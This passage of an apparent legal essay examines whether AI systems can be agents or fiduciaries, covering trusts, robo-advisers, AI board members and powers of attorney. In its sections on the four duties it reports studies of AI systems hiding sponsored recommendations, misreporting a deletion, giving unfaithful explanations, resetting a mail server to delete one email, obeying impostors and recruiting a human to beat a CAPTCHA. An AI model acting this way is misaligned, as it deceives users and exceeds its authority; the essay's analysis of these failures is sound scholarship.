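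Credit cards come under a different statute, the Truth in Lending Act, which generally caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. Whether use is unauthorized again depends on authority, including apparent authority, so Ruth could have similar trouble after giving her system the card. Cardholders can also dispute charges for goods they did not accept, which gives Ruth a reason to refuse the delivery. But a refund from the bank does not cancel the sale, and the shop could still sue her for the price.

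### Strict attribution or more defenses?

Article 8 starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system bears the risk of what it does. This is reasonable because the shop cannot see what Ruth told her system, while she chose the system and could have limited it to one item. Letting her disown its purchases too easily would also allow her to keep the laptops if they became scarce and blame the software if their price fell. A court might not be able to tell a real malfunction from a change of mind.

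Reversing a sale can hurt other people. B2C2's program sold almost a third of its bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. The majority in *Quoine* thought traders who had agreed to let programs make their contracts, without keeping any right to review them, should not get "another last look" from a judge.

This is more persuasive for professional traders than for Ruth, who cannot negotiate a shop's terms. Mance also pointed out that parties could always have dealt with mistakes in their contracts, yet the law of mistake exists. Serious errors can happen without anyone being careless, for instance if a mouse eats through a cable or a hacker disconnects it. Mance thought a court could protect outsiders by refusing relief when one of them had already bought the property in good faith, and nobody had argued that this was a problem for Quoine.

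The strongest reason for allowing defenses is that a seller should not be better off legally because software replaced the clerk who would have noticed the error. Low and Mik, in a commentary quoted by the Singapore Court of Appeal, warned that if only knowledge at the moment of contracting counted, companies that trade by program could never know of a mistake, however egregious, and the doctrine would never apply to them. The majority answered that a programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake. But its test still requires that only a mistaken person would accept the offer, which will rarely be true of a shop's ordinary prices.

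A fairer rule would treat the order as Ruth's but let her cancel it if reasonable checks by the shop would have caught the error and returning the goods would leave the shop no worse off. A court could read Section 153 this way by judging what the shop had "reason to know" from the data its software had. Ruth could then cancel the repeated orders but not the bulk purchase.

Providers are trying to prevent these disputes. The Future of Privacy Forum lists confirmation prompts, alerts, limits on the size of purchases, and logs of what a system did and why. A prompt reading "Buy 12 laptops for $13,800?" would probably have prevented three of the four versions of Ruth's problem, though she would have had to check her phone. In the fourth version, the malfunction, each order was for one laptop, so that prompt would not have appeared, and the system might have resubmitted an order she had already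 approved. A log could then help her prove what had happened. The shop's return policy may also help her. European Union law generally gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase without giving a reason, but American law has no general equivalent.

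## Whether software can owe fiduciary duties

If Ruth's AI system moved $200,000 of her savings into a fund that charges 1.2% a year when a nearly identical fund charges 0.1%, she would pay about $2,200 a year more in fees. The rules on mistakes would not help her, because the order was valid and nobody was mistaken about its terms. If a human agent had picked the expensive fund because it paid him a secret commission, Ruth could sue him for disloyalty. With an AI system, she would first have to find somebody who owed her a duty of loyalty.

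### The four duties

An agent owes the principal duties of loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure. Scholars disagree about the exact list, and some treat confidentiality as a separate duty, but these four cover most disputes. Suppose Ruth's nephew manages her savings:

- Loyalty means acting for Ruth's benefit in everything connected with the job. Under the Restatement rules that Kolt sets out, an agent may not profit personally from the principal's transactions, support the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. The nephew breaches this duty if he takes a secret commission from a fund, even if the fund does well.
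- Care means the competence and diligence that agents in similar circumstances normally show. He breaches it if he puts everything into one company without reading its accounts. Losing money is not a breach in itself, and trying hard is not a defense.
- Obedience means staying within his authority and following Ruth's lawful instructions. If she has ruled out tobacco shares and he buys some, he is in breach even if the price doubles.
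- Disclosure means making a reasonable effort to tell her facts that she would want to know or that matter to the job. He breaches it if he learns that a fund has tripled its fee and keeps quiet.

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) gives two common justifications for fiduciary duties. One is that people who entrust their money or health to an expert become vulnerable to that expert. The other, from the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, is that no contract can cover everything. Ruth cannot write instructions for every fund and every market, so the duties supply the terms she would have negotiated if negotiating took no time or money. Both justifications seem to apply just as well when she gives the job to software.

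### Behaving loyally and owing loyalty

A program owes an investor no duty of loyalty, even if it always picks the cheapest suitable fund and so serves her better than a crooked broker would. She can sue a broker who cheats her and recover his commission, but she has no claim against the program if an update makes it select expensive funds.

The argument that software cannot owe a fiduciary duty shares three premises with the argument that it cannot be an agent. The premises are that a fiduciary must be a legal person, must have accepted the role, and must have something a court can enforce the duty against. This is usually assets, though professionals also have licenses and reputations to lose.

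*United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) comes closest to a judicial statement on whether software can owe fiduciary duties. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors, had used Anthropic's AI system Claude to prepare reports on his possible defense, though his lawyers had not asked him to. When the FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, he claimed attorney-client privilege. Rakoff, a federal trial judge in New York, rejected the claim, reasoning in part that privilege requires a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties, and that no such relationship "exists, or could exist" between a user and Claude.

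Rakoff was deciding what prosecutors could read, not whether anyone had to compensate Heppner for bad advice. He had already held that the privilege claim failed because Claude is not an attorney, and he took the passage about fiduciary duties from a law professor's essay, not from a case on agency. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and say it threatens the access to legal services that AI tools can provide. Even so, the passage is consistent with ordinary law, under which an AI system is not a person and so has no duties.

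The premise about enforcement is weaker. Kolt cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who point out that robots maximize whatever their programmers tell them to, so a damages award deters a robot only if someone has written the cost into its program. But the philosopher Matthew Oliver argues that a program made to give weight to its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else, which is the problem agency law exists to solve.

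But fines work on corporations, which do not feel them either, because the people who own and run them care about the money. If a legislature made an AI system a legal person, gave it a bank account and put people in charge of it, a court could enforce duties against it in much the same way.

### Software with no interests of its own

One could argue that software needs no duty of loyalty because it has no reason to be disloyal. It has no financial needs and gains nothing from a commission. Some legal scholars made this argument when contracting by computer was new. Margaret Radin, for example, noted in 2000 that people trusted computers more than humans in some respects because computers "do not embezzle."

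Kolt answers that this work came decades before today's systems, which can deceive users and strategically withhold information. Evidence that AI systems pursue interests of their own is still limited, though growing. But private companies build the most advanced systems for profit. Even without interests of its own, Ruth's system might have steered her toward a fund that paid its provider, as the shopping system favored retailers that shared revenue with its developer.

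Lee describes the developers of an AI system as "shadow principals" with this kind of influence. In Lee's words, they exert "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over what the system does while it supposedly acts for the user. A few months earlier, Stocker and Lehr (2025) had used the same term in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* for a wider group that includes platforms and advertisers.

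Agency law has long had rules for agents who serve two principals. The agent generally needs the informed consent of both, and an agent who hides the second principal is in breach. But with an AI system, there is no agent to commit the breach, and the provider has never agreed to be anyone's principal. Lee wants to adapt agency law to this problem rather than abandon it.

A provider can influence its software without making it disloyal to the user. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, warn that a system with undivided loyalty to its user would ignore its provider's safety rules and could become a henchman. Human agents are also bound by outside rules, and a broker who refuses to launder a client's money has not betrayed the client. The duty of loyalty is meant to prevent conduct such as taking a hidden commission. Lee's term covers both safety rules and this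 kind of self-dealing, so a law based on it would need to distinguish them.

### The evidence on each duty

Cheong and colleagues argue that AI systems cannot fulfill any of the four duties, and collect experiments and incidents on each. Their best evidence on loyalty is a study by Addison Wu and colleagues in which 23 language models recommended products to shoppers. The researchers gave the models commercial incentives through system prompts, which are instructions that the shopper does not see. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Some promoted payday loans. Better technology alone will not solve this problem, because a more capable model might follow the provider's commercial instructions more skillfully.

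Another example comes from a study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, who watched AI systems work with email accounts and files. One system handed over 124 emails containing Social Security numbers, bank details and medical records after someone other than its owner said the request was urgent. Cheong and colleagues class this as disloyalty because the system served an outsider. It looks more like carelessness, since the system gained nothing from the disclosure. A human assistant who fell for the same trick would probably face a claim for breach of care or confidentiality.

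On disclosure, one of Shapira's systems told a researcher that it had deleted certain names, but it had removed them only from its memory file, and they were still in the text of the current session. The problem is more general. Miles Turpin and colleagues found that a model's answer could depend on something irrelevant, such as the position of the correct option in earlier examples, while its explanation left this out. If Ruth's AI system said it had chosen a fund for its low risk, she could not be sure that this was the reason. Systems are also bad at predicting how much they will cost to run. Longju Bai and colleagues found that the same model could use thirty times as much computing on one run of a coding task as on another run of the same task.

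On the duty of care, another system in Shapira's study reset an entire mail server to delete one email. Stephan Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 leading systems and found that over 18 months their consistency had not improved as much as their accuracy. Cheong and colleagues add that courts have no professional standard for judging an AI system, whereas licensing exams and malpractice cases have established one for brokers and surgeons. This seems less of an obstacle than they suggest because, as long as some person owed the duty, a judge could ask whether a careful human broker would have made the same trade.

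Obedience includes following lawful instructions and refusing unlawful ones, and systems have failed at both. In simulated negotiations, they often broke limits their users had set. They have also taken orders from the wrong people. In one of Shapira's tests, an impostor gained administrator access just by copying a display name.

The paper acknowledges that leading systems may look different within a year, and some failures of care and obedience will probably become rarer. More importantly, failing to perform a duty is different from being unable to owe one. A broker who is disloyal, careless, disobedient and secretive still owes all four duties, which is why his client can sue him. But the evidence does undermine the optimist's reply, because it shows that software without interests of its own can still do what fiduciary law exists to prevent.

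### Designing systems to fiduciary standards

Benthall and Shekman leave the duty where it is and try to improve the software. By "Fiduciary AI" they mean a system that upholds the duties its operator owes, so their proposal does not require software to be a person. Their procedure for designing or auditing such a system has six steps. For a firm that manages Ruth's savings with an AI system, they would work roughly like this:

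1. Context: The firm identifies the setting, here investment management, and the rules that apply there.
2. Identification: It decides who the principals are. Ruth is one, but the fund companies that pay the firm are not.
3. Assessment: It works out what is in Ruth's best interests as an investor.
4. Aggregation: If it serves many clients, it decides how to weigh their interests when they conflict.
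5. Loyalty: It aligns the system with those interests and adds specific rules, such as a ban on undisclosed commissions.
6. Care: It tests the system to the standard that the setting requires.

The third step is the hardest technically. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers what people want from what they do. It models a person as choosing whatever maximizes the reward now plus β times the expected value of what follows, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. If β is 0.95 a year, $1,000 in ten years counts for about $599 today, compared with about $107 if β is 0.80.

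Suppose Ruth keeps most of her savings in cash. She may be impatient, or patient but afraid of losses, and her behavior doesn't show which. Or she may never have gotten around to investing, in which case her behavior is a poor guide to her interests. People often hire a fiduciary because they do not trust their own choices.

The law sometimes defines what serving a beneficiary means. Under the prudent investor rule for trusts, a trustee serves the beneficiaries by managing risk and return across the whole portfolio. This rule is much easier to program than Ruth's psychology, though it may not allow for her objection to oil companies. Benthall and Shekman imagine courts developing a similar "prudent user rule," under which a social media company could not treat the time people spend on an addictive service as proof that it is good for them.

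For the fourth step, Benthall and Shekman cite a theorem that when people rank three or more possible outcomes, any voting rule that picks a single winner either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes rewards people for misstating their preferences. Fiduciary law is less demanding, since a trustee with several beneficiaries need not treat them equally but must not let self-interest or favoritism affect the way their interests are balanced.

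Their view of loyalty fits trustees better than agents. They prefer a "best interests" model to one based on obedience, because users' instructions are always incomplete and a system's design can manipulate what they ask for. Under this model, an email service might keep deleted messages for a few days in case the user deleted them by accident. But if the firm is Ruth's agent and its system keeps a fund she has told it to sell, the firm is in breach, even if the system correctly predicted a recovery.

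Benthall and Shekman say their procedure may be necessary for compliance but is never sufficient. Records from each step could help a firm defend itself or help Ruth prove a breach. But the records would not create a duty, and a provider that owes Ruth no duty of loyalty could skip the procedure.

### Handing over the decision

A firm that does owe Ruth fiduciary duties also faces limits on how much of its job it can hand over. The general rule, expressed in the Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, is that a delegate cannot delegate. Kolt explains that under the Restatement, an agent can usually appoint a subagent only when something the principal said or did makes it reasonable to believe that she consents, or when an emergency requires action and the agent cannot reach her. The agent remains responsible to her for what the subagent does.

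The rule protects judgment that the principal entrusted to a particular person, so it does not cover routine tasks. Ruth's nephew can use a spreadsheet and let the bank carry out his transfers. He can also use an AI system that compares the fees of 300 funds, since it only informs him. If it recommends one, he is still making the decision, provided he considers the recommendation and is prepared to reject it. But if he lets the system trade without his approval and only glances at a monthly statement, it is making the choices Ruth asked him to make.

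Existing law does not clearly settle whether he may do this. The rule on subagents does not strictly apply, because a subagent must be a person. If the system is a tool, its trades are legally his own, and a court would ask whether he took enough care in choosing the system, setting its limits and checking its work. On this view, he would need Ruth's consent to give his cousin complete control, but not to give it to software.

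That would be a strange result, because Ruth chose her nephew for his judgment and loses it whether his replacement is a cousin or a computer. A court could avoid the problem by reading his authority narrowly, so that permission to choose investments does not include permission to let something else choose them. Her informed consent would remove the objection, and a well-known custom of using such systems for this kind of work might too.

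Requiring the nephew to approve each trade might not achieve much. Kolt quotes three legal scholars on how hard it is for humans to monitor systems "designed to improve on human performance." If the system proposes 400 trades a day and he approves each one in two seconds, he is hardly exercising judgment. He would contribute more by deciding in advance which funds the system may buy and how much it may put into each.

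The rule on subagents applies in full when software recruits people. Kolt notes that researchers have used the language model GPT-4 to recruit a crowd worker to complete a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out. If the nephew's system hired a freelancer to negotiate with Ruth's bank, the freelancer could be a subagent, and the nephew would then need Ruth's authority to appoint one. Trustees, investment advisers and company directors have their own statutory rules on delegation.

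### Putting the duty on the provider

The nephew is the fiduciary when he uses an AI system for Ruth, and he answers to her for the result. If she uses the system herself, he is not involved, and the only other possible fiduciary is the provider.

Stern and Greenwood suggest in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that existing law may already make some software providers agents. If a company operates a shopping system for its customers, a customer could argue that the company itself agreed to act for her and used the software as its tool. A court would look at how she set up and used the system and at the terms she accepted. Her argument might be stronger than the one that failed in the Priceline case if she can change her instructions while the system is working, which Priceline's customers could not do after placing a bid.

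Stern and Greenwood found that some providers' terms already describe the relationship with customers as agency, and they think accepting certain fiduciary duties could attract customers. They suggest that other providers might prefer to act as independent contractors. That label would not by itself rule out agency, since lawyers and brokers are often both independent contractors and agents. A provider could also pay another company to serve as the customer's agent, much as some payment firms take on a seller's liability by becoming the "merchant of record." Cheong and colleagues want providers whose systems are not fiduciaries to tell users so plainly, as financial firms do when they disclose whether they are acting as fiduciaries or brokers.

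Legislatures could impose the duty whatever the terms say. In 2015 the law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating technology companies as "information fiduciaries" because they hold so much data about their users. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that these companies' directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. Benthall and Shekman answer that directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so a duty to users would be one more legal limit. However, a company that earns money by selling access to its users would still face a real conflict.

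Kolt considers a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty, which would require an AI system to justify how its actions serve the user. Ruth would then be owed an explanation of the expensive fund without having to prove that a commission existed. But given Turpin's findings, a court should not rely only on the system's own account.

No American court appears to have held that a provider owes its users a duty of loyalty simply because its AI system acts for them, and no general statute appears to impose one. Two federal bills that did not become law, the Data Care Act of 2021 and the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, would have put duties of loyalty on companies that handle personal data.

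The European Union went further, but only for services that help people control who uses their data. According to the preamble of its Data Governance Act of 2022, these services should "bear fiduciary duty towards the individuals," and Article 12 requires them to act in those individuals' best interests. The act does not extend this duty to a system that picks investments.

India's data protection act of 2023 uses the word "fiduciary" more freely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) covers the act's rules for "significant data fiduciaries." The word may mean less here than it usually does. Benthall and Shekman thought that "data fiduciary" in an earlier draft of the law meant roughly the same as "data controller" in European law, the organization that decides how to use personal data.

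American states have instead given chatbot providers specific duties. California's law, signed in October 2025, requires platforms to remind users that they are talking to a machine, and to repeat the reminder every three hours for minors (Fortune (2025)). Platforms must also have a protocol for preventing self-harm content. Oregon and Washington let individuals sue providers for statutory damages, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Telling Ruth that she is dealing with software would not stop the software from choosing the fund that pays its provider.

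## Trustees, investment advisers and company directors

Ruth would struggle to show that a software provider owes her loyalty merely because its system handles her money. Trustees, investment advisers and company directors owe fiduciary duties because of their positions, even without a special promise. The harder questions are who can hold these positions and how much of the work the holder can leave to software.

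### Who can be a trustee

Suppose Ruth's aunt in West Virginia dies and leaves $300,000 in trust. Ruth gets the income for life, and her nephew gets whatever is left when she dies.

West Virginia, like most states but unlike Delaware, has adopted the Uniform Trust Code. The code's definition of "person" ends with "any other legal or commercial entity," as does the definition in the act on powers of attorney, and the argument that this phrase covers software is no stronger here. Under section 701, the person named as trustee can accept the office by taking delivery of the trust property or by starting to do the work. A trustee also has to be the legal owner of the property, so although a program could log in to a brokerage account and place trades, the account would still have to be in some person's name.

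If the aunt's will named an AI system anyway, Ruth would probably not lose her income. Section 704 makes the office of trustee vacant if the person named does not exist, and a court would probably apply the same rule to an AI system. Ruth and her nephew could then agree on a replacement, or a court could appoint one.

### What a trustee can hand over

A human trustee might still want software to do most of the work. Traditionally, trustees could delegate clerical tasks but not decisions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Sec. 807. Delegation by trustee* still begins with a duty not to delegate "acts involving the exercise of judgment and discretion," but then makes a very wide exception for whatever a prudent trustee of comparable skills could properly delegate.

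The West Virginia Legislature's *§44D-8-807. Delegation by trustee* includes the same exception but not the traditional rule. The trustee must use reasonable care in choosing an agent, setting the terms of the delegation and periodically reviewing what the agent does. The agent owes the trust a duty to take reasonable care to comply with those terms. In Oregon's version, reproduced in PocketLaw's *UTC 807. Delegation by trustee*, a trustee who takes these steps is not liable for the agent's actions.

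Because of this protection, whom Ruth can sue can depend on how the trustee gets the software. Suppose the trustee hires an investment firm, checks its record, gives it written limits and reviews its trades every quarter. If the firm's AI system then breaks those limits and loses $60,000, Ruth's claim is against the firm. If the trustee instead subscribes to the same system and lets it trade directly, there may be no agent, because the provider will probably say it only licensed a product. Ruth would then have to sue the trustee for carelessness. A cautious trustee therefore has a good reason to hire a firm that uses the software instead of using it without one.

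### Solum's artificial trustee

The best-known argument about going further is in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), where Solum imagined a program gradually taking over the administration of trusts.

In the first stage, the program invests, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax returns, while a human trustee reviews its work and makes the final investment decisions. In the second, programs invest better than people. Settlors (the people who set up trusts) start requiring trustees to follow the program's advice, and one human can be trustee of thousands of trusts with almost no work to do on each. In the third, a settlor names the program itself as trustee to save the human trustee's fee.

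Solum thought the second stage was probably lawful even under the older rule on delegation, because a settlor can waive that rule and a trustee who uses a program has not delegated anything to another person. A court might even treat the program as part of the terms of the trust, so that a trustee who obeyed it would be following the settlor's instructions. This last argument has a limit, because a trustee must sometimes depart from terms that no longer serve the trust's purpose, and somebody has to notice when that happens.

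Existing law did not provide for the third stage. The *Restatement (Second) of Trusts* allowed humans, governments and corporations to be trustees. Infants and insane persons could also be trustees, though a court could remove them, so eligibility did not depend on competence. Solum asked instead what the law should do, and considered two objections.

The first objection is that a program could not take responsibility, since it has no money to pay for a loss and cannot go to jail. Solum answered that it could carry insurance against careless mistakes, perhaps more cheaply than a human could. Insurers may refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing such as theft, but if punishment is meant to deter theft, a program that cannot steal does not need to be punished. Solum admitted that this answer works less well if punishment is about what wrongdoers deserve.

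The answer about theft was reasonable for the program Solum described, which could do only what a simple trust required. It is weaker for current AI systems, given the experiments in which language models promoted sponsored products and hid the sponsorship. Solum anticipated this problem in a footnote, writing that a sufficiently intelligent system might break securities law on its own initiative, using inside information gathered from other systems.

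The second objection is that a trustee needs judgment. Solum gave three examples:

- A trust instructs the trustee to buy bonds of the Imperial Russian government, and then a revolution makes them worthless. A program might go on buying them because they looked cheap.
- One beneficiary unexpectedly needs money now, and paying her would leave less for the next. The trustee has to be fair to both.
- Somebody sues the trust, and the trustee has to decide whether to settle and whether its lawyers are wasting its money.

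Solum replied that settlors could write simpler trusts or arrange for a human to take over in a crisis, and that humans often handle lawsuits badly too. But no lawyer can anticipate every change, and in 1992 Solum did not expect software to cope with complex new situations soon. An AI system today could easily find out that a government had fallen and suggest other bonds. The example about fairness is still difficult, though for a different reason. If Ruth needed $30,000 for medical treatment and her nephew objected, a court would usually accept the trustee's decision if it was made in good faith. A judge can question a human trustee about whether it was, but it is unclear what good faith would mean for a program.

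Solum argued against treating a human who must be ready to take over from a program as the real trustee. He compared the program to a friend who agrees to run a simple trust and to step aside if there is a lawsuit. If no lawsuit came, nobody would say that the real trustee was some unknown lawyer who might have replaced the friend. The comparison is convincing about who does the work, but Ruth could sue the friend for mistakes made before stepping aside, while the human standing by for a program would deny responsibility for anything the program did earlier. Solum also thought the law should not accept a program that would abandon a trust whenever someone sued it.

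### Robo-advisers

A robo-adviser is an online service that asks clients about their goals and then invests for them automatically. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 permits this because it regulates the firm rather than the program. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2017), robo-advisers are registered investment advisers that use algorithms to give advice, with the same fiduciary obligations as other registered advisers. SEC staff published guidance that year on what robo-advisers should disclose, how they can make their advice suitable and how they should supervise their own compliance.

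The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) confirmed that automated advisers owe the full fiduciary duty. It also describes an adviser's functions as those that "the adviser, as agent, has agreed to assume for the client, its principal." If Ruth puts her $200,000 with a robo-adviser, a legal person therefore owes her loyalty, which was not the case when she used an AI system by herself.

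The duty has two parts. Under the duty of care, the firm must make a reasonable inquiry into Ruth's finances, experience and goals, and its advice must be in her best interest. An online questionnaire may be enough at first, but if the firm advises her continuously and learns that she has retired, it may have to ask again. Under the duty of loyalty, it must eliminate any conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for her to give informed consent. The firm and Ruth can agree to narrow the service, for instance to a single financial plan, but they cannot agree that the firm is not a fiduciary, so terms of use that deny the relationship will not remove the duty.

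The largest case so far involved Charles Schwab. Its robo-adviser charged no advisory fee, but it kept part of each client's money in cash at Schwab's own bank, which lent the cash out at a higher interest rate than it paid clients and kept the difference. *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (InvestmentNews, 2022) reports that the portfolios held from 6% to 29.4% in cash between March 2015 and November 2018. LexBlog reports the allegation that managers chose an average of 12.5% to avoid charging a fee. On Ruth's savings, that would be $25,000 in cash. If her other investments returned 6% and the cash 1%, she would earn $1,250 less a year than if the cash were invested too.

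Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" set the amount of cash in their portfolios. Its own data showed that under most market conditions, holding that cash would earn clients less for the same risk. To settle the case, three Schwab companies agreed to pay the clients $187 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The total was made up of about $52 million in profits and interest and a $135 million civil penalty (SEC, *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees*, 2022).

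A similar case, the SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026), followed in March 2026. In its no-fee accounts, Ally Invest put 30% of each client's money in cash, partly so that related companies could make up for the missing fees. The SEC found that Ally had breached its fiduciary duty by not properly disclosing this conflict. Ally had also told clients that it used Modern Portfolio Theory, a method of balancing risk and return, when it used the method only for the other 70%. The company paid $500,000 to the Treasury, again without admitting or denying the findings.

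In both cases, humans set the amount of cash and the software carried out their decision. The law would be harder to apply if a system had learned by itself that holding more cash raised the firm's revenue. But the SEC only had to prove that Ally was negligent, not that it intended to deceive anyone. Firms must also deal with conflicts that might influence their advice "consciously or unconsciously." A firm that trained a system on its own revenue and never checked the results would therefore have a poor defense.

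Clients have weaker remedies than the SEC. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a client can cancel an unlawful advisory contract and recover what she paid under it, but cannot sue for damages under the Advisers Act. A client of a no-fee robo-adviser might have no payments to recover, so she would need a claim under state law.

The SEC has not written special rules for AI. In 2025 it withdrew a proposal that would have made firms "eliminate or neutralize" conflicts from their use of AI, according to Cohen Milstein's *Two Administrations, Two Divergent Approaches in Regulating Investment Advisors' AI Use* (2025). Firms can therefore still address these conflicts through disclosure, even if few clients read it. In February 2026 Brian Daly, who directed the SEC's investment management division, acknowledged that liability worries were slowing the use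 of AI but thought these worries "should not be insurmountable" (Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026)). By October the division's director was telling advisers not to wait for guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

The law is less clear if Ruth connects a general-purpose AI system to an ordinary brokerage account. The Advisers Act covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the Act excludes publishers of impersonal investment newsletters. A system that recommends a fund based on Ruth's balance gives personal advice, so its provider could not easily rely on that exception. The provider could still argue that its business is software, not investment advice. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage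 AI Agents* reports that House Democrats have asked the SEC for its views on advice and trading by AI systems at retail brokerages, including the developers' accountability.

### Company directors

A company can be a trustee or an investment adviser, but it cannot be a director in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation statute requires every director to be a "natural person," which excludes companies and software. Under section 141(a), the board must manage the company or direct those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Directors can let software set prices or order stock, but they must keep overseeing the business.

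Directors can also take advice from software, though the statute protects them better when the advice comes through a person. Under section 141(e), a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers and employees, is "fully protected." So is a director who relies in good faith on advice from any other "person" whom the company chose with reasonable care and whom the director reasonably believes to be an expert.

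Suppose Ruth is a director of a Delaware company that is thinking of buying a competitor. If the finance chief uses an AI system to value the competitor, checks the result and presents it to the board, Ruth can rely on the finance chief's report. The same is true if a consulting firm does the valuation with the same software. If the directors ask the system themselves and follow its answer, no officer or expert has reported anything to them. They would have only a weak argument that the answer is a company record they could rely on.

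Even a report from a person does not protect directors who fail to examine it. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a 20-minute talk by its chief executive, who had not read the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held them liable, explaining that the statute protects "good faith, not blind, reliance." A board that approved an AI system's recommendation without asking what data it had used would be in a similar position. Delaware has since let companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

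UK law is slightly more flexible. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have at least one director who is a natural person, but the others can be companies. A firm that runs an AI system could therefore be a director alongside a human, and the firm itself would owe a director's duties. In 2015 Parliament passed a general ban on corporate directors, with exceptions allowed, but the government did not bring it into force for years. Either way, the software could not be a director, because even the British definition requires a "person."

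### The announced AI directors and chief executives

Several organizations have nevertheless announced that software has joined their boards. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said that VITAL, a program that assessed biotechnology companies, would vote on its investments. Hong Kong law did not recognize the program as a director, and the firm later described it as a board member with observer status. The human board members could agree not to invest without VITAL's approval, but the decision was still legally theirs.

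In 2024 International Holding Company, a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, made an AI system called Aiden Insight a non-voting observer on its board. An observer attends meetings and comments but is not a director, so the appointment did not conflict with the law on who can be a director.

In October 2025, Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, presented its system SKAI as a voting member of its board. Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors. Unless the separate legislation on the fund makes an exception, SKAI's vote can have effect only if the human directors choose to follow it.

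The "chief executives" have even less legal substance. The Chinese game company NetDragon named a program called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary in 2022, and the rum maker Dictador gave the title to a robot called Mika. Dictador's human executives continued to make the major decisions. Delaware lets a company choose its officers' titles, and it expressly requires directors, but not officers, to be natural persons. But officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors, and software cannot owe those duties. The bills in Ohio and Missouri would bar AI systems from serving as directors or officers.

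### The case for artificial directors

The argument for going further is that software could avoid some weaknesses of current boards. Most directors of large companies are part-time, see mainly what management chooses to show them and may be friends of the chief executive. An AI system could read every contract and complaint, and would not be influenced by friendship. The law professor Martin Petrin argued in 2019 that software would eventually be able to replace human directors, and that a single program might do the whole board's work.

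Insurance and exemptions mean that directors almost never personally pay damages, which weakens the usual reply that shareholders need someone to sue. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases in about 25 years in which outside directors (those who are not also executives) of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs themselves. Courts and regulators can still question human directors under oath and bar them from office, and many directors care about their reputations, but these checks have no obvious equivalent for software.

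A better reply is that the system may not be independent of management. Someone has to select it, write its instructions and decide what information it gets, and in most companies that would be management. A chief executive who didn't like the system's objections could change its settings, which is much easier than persuading shareholders to remove a stubborn director. If many companies used the same model, they might also make the same mistake at the same time.

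A less drastic reform would let companies serve as directors. Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson proposed in 2014 that a corporation be allowed to hire another firm as its board. Their proposal was not mainly about AI, but such a firm could use as much software as it liked, and its own assets and reputation would be at stake. To allow this, Delaware would have to change "natural person" to "person" in section 141(b). That change would make a firm that runs an AI system eligible to be a director, but not the system itself.

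## Powers of attorney over property

A Delaware company cannot appoint another company as its director, but an individual usually has a wider choice of who manages her money. With a power of attorney, a person (the principal) can authorize an agent to pay her bills, sell her house and trade her investments. The agent's acts bind her as if she had performed them herself.

An ordinary agent's authority can end when the principal loses capacity, which is when Ruth would need help most. A *durable* power of attorney continues after that. Under NCCUSL's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), which most states have enacted, often with changes, every power of attorney is durable unless the document says otherwise. The drafters reversed the rule of an older uniform act because they assumed that most people would rather choose an agent than have a court appoint a guardian.

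Durability also makes the document dangerous, because after a stroke Ruth can no longer read her statements, question a payment or fire the agent. The act therefore imposes some duties that the document cannot remove. It also lets relatives, caregivers and others ask a court to review what the agent has done.

The power starts when Ruth signs, unless she makes it start later, such as when she becomes incapacitated. An impairment counts as incapacity only if she cannot evaluate information, or make or communicate decisions, "even with the use of technological assistance." If an AI system explains her bank statements well enough for her to decide what to do, her agent may not have any power yet. A system that makes the decisions for her wouldn't have this effect, because she has to make them herself.

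### A document that names an AI system

Suppose Ruth lives in a state that has enacted the act unchanged. She fills in the act's standard form, writes her AI system's name on the line for the agent, and signs before a notary.

Software probably cannot be appointed as an agent under a power of attorney, because an agent must be a "person." The uniform act defines an agent as "a person granted authority to act for a principal." Its definition of "person" includes companies, but the catch-all at the end probably does not cover software. The definition also lists an "instrumentality," which is the Restatement's word for a computer program, but in the uniform act it means a government body. The West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* defines both terms the same way. Utah Code's *Definitions for chapter* also requires an agent to be a "person." It does not define the word, but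 Utah's ban on AI personhood makes it hard to argue that software qualifies.

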